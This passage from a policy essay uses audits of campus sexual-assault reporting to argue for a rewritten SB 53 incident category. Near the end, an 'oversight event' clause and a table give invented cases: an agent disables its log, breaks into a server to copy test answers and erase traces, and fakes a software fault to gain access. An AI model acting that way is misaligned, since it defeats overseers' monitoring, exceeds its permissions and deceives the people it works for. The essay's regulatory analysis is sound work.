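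*Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), by University of Kansas law professor Corey Rayburn Yung, tested whether universities report more assaults when the Department of Education is checking their figures. The study used data from 269 universities with at least 10,000 students (University of Kansas, *Professor*, 2015). The department had audited 31 large schools with on-campus housing between 2001 and 2012. Yung compared the number of assaults these schools reported during an audit with their figures for the years before and after (abstract reprinted by PreventConnect, 2015).

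Reported sexual assaults rose by an average of about 44 percent during audits and then fell back to their earlier level. Aggravated assaults, robberies and burglaries showed no similar rise, according to the American Psychological Association's press release, *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015).

If the audit figures are correct, a university that reports 100 assaults in an ordinary year should have reported 144, so it left out 44 of 144, or 31 percent. The University of Kansas headline that universities underreport "by as much as 44 percent" therefore overstates the missing share. But even the audit figures leave out assaults that victims never reported.

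The pattern could have another cause. Most of the audits followed complaints about how a school had handled violent crime, so they may have started in unusually bad years, after which the numbers would have fallen anyway. The steady burglary figures rule out a general crime wave or improvement in record-keeping, but not a rise in sexual assaults alone.

More victims might also come forward when a scandal is in the news. Penn State's reported rate rose 14-fold during one investigation, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story*. Campus Safety Magazine's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) says that victims coming forward could not account for the rise in Yung's study. Undercounting remains the most natural explanation because the rise and fall track the audits so closely, though some of the 31 schools showed no rise.

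These audits began with a visit of a few days and could continue for a year or more, so administrators knew when to be careful. An unannounced audit of randomly chosen past months would leave them no period when they could safely be less careful. Yung's results suggest that this would work better, but he didn't test it. He recommended more frequent audits and probation for violators instead.

Audits are expensive, and like OSHA's checks of injury logs, they can miss whatever the organization never wrote down. But so few companies train frontier models that California could audit all of them each year, an advantage over regulators enforcing the Clery Act, under which more than 11,000 American schools must report.

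### Employees and penalties

Employees can tell a regulator which incident logs to inspect. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Starting in January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish anonymized information about employees' reports each year, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own yearly report on incidents. If employees described six serious events and developers reported none, the state would have good reason to investigate. But managers might respond by telling fewer people about incidents, which would also leave fewer people able to fix them.

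Kaplow and Shavell's condition, extended to include stigma, requires the penalty for misclassifying an event to be at least the full cost of using the correct label divided by the chance of detection. If the correct label would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and the state detects one misclassification in five, the penalty must be at least $100 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so at the same detection rate the developer would use the correct label only if it cost less than $200,000. Universities faced Clery Act fines of up to $35,000 per violation, and Yung found that schools that had paid fines later behaved much like those that hadn't.

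A very large penalty for misclassification would bring back Arlen's problem, because the safest way to avoid misclassifying an event is not to find it. It could also lead companies to report defensively, as some did when they disclosed cyberattacks under the SEC's "material" heading without identifying any material impact. A rule can limit both effects by reserving the large penalty for companies that knew the facts and chose the wrong category anyway. To make this provable, the rule could require developers to log every event they considered reporting but didn't, with their reasons. Auditors could sample the log, and an honest company could use it in its defense.

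### One clause of SB 53, rewritten

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover OpenAI's hack. The natural place to start is the fourth category of critical safety incident, for models that deceive their developers outside tests of deception. It doesn't require harm, but it still depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk. A version based on observable facts might read:

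> A frontier model (a) disables, alters or bypasses one of its developer's controls, logs or monitors, or (b) enters a computer system without its operator's permission. This does not include behavior that was listed in advance in a written test plan and stayed inside an isolated test environment.

The developer would report such an "oversight event" within 72 hours of any employee or contractor learning the facts, and the state would decide how serious it was. Three invented events show what changes:

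| Event | Current wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| During routine programming, an agent turns off its activity log for 11 minutes to make a program run faster, and tells the engineer | No, because it deceived nobody | Yes, though the state would probably rate it as minor |
| In a test of chemistry knowledge, an agent breaks into a university's server, copies the answers and deletes the evidence from its log | Only if the developer decides that this materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, on both grounds |
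| During ordinary work, an agent invents a software fault so that an engineer will give it access to a restricted system | Only if the developer decides that this materially increased catastrophic risk | No, because the engineer gave permission |

The first event shows the drawback of a low threshold, since someone has to write a report about 11 minutes of missing log entries and someone else has to read it. The new wording works as intended for the second event, because the university's records can show that the agent was there, whatever the developer thinks about catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would have been reportable too, because those agents also left their test environment.

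The new wording doesn't cover the third event, in which an agent lies to its supervisors to gain access, because the lie worked. This is a serious flaw, since such an agent is close to what lawmakers had in mind. It would be better to add the new clause as a fifth category and leave the fourth in place. The developer would still have to decide whether to report the third event, but if it decided not to, an auditor could read its reasons in the log.

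A developer could also shrink the new category of unauthorized entries by giving its agents permission in advance to use every system it runs. Its agents would then have more freedom than before.
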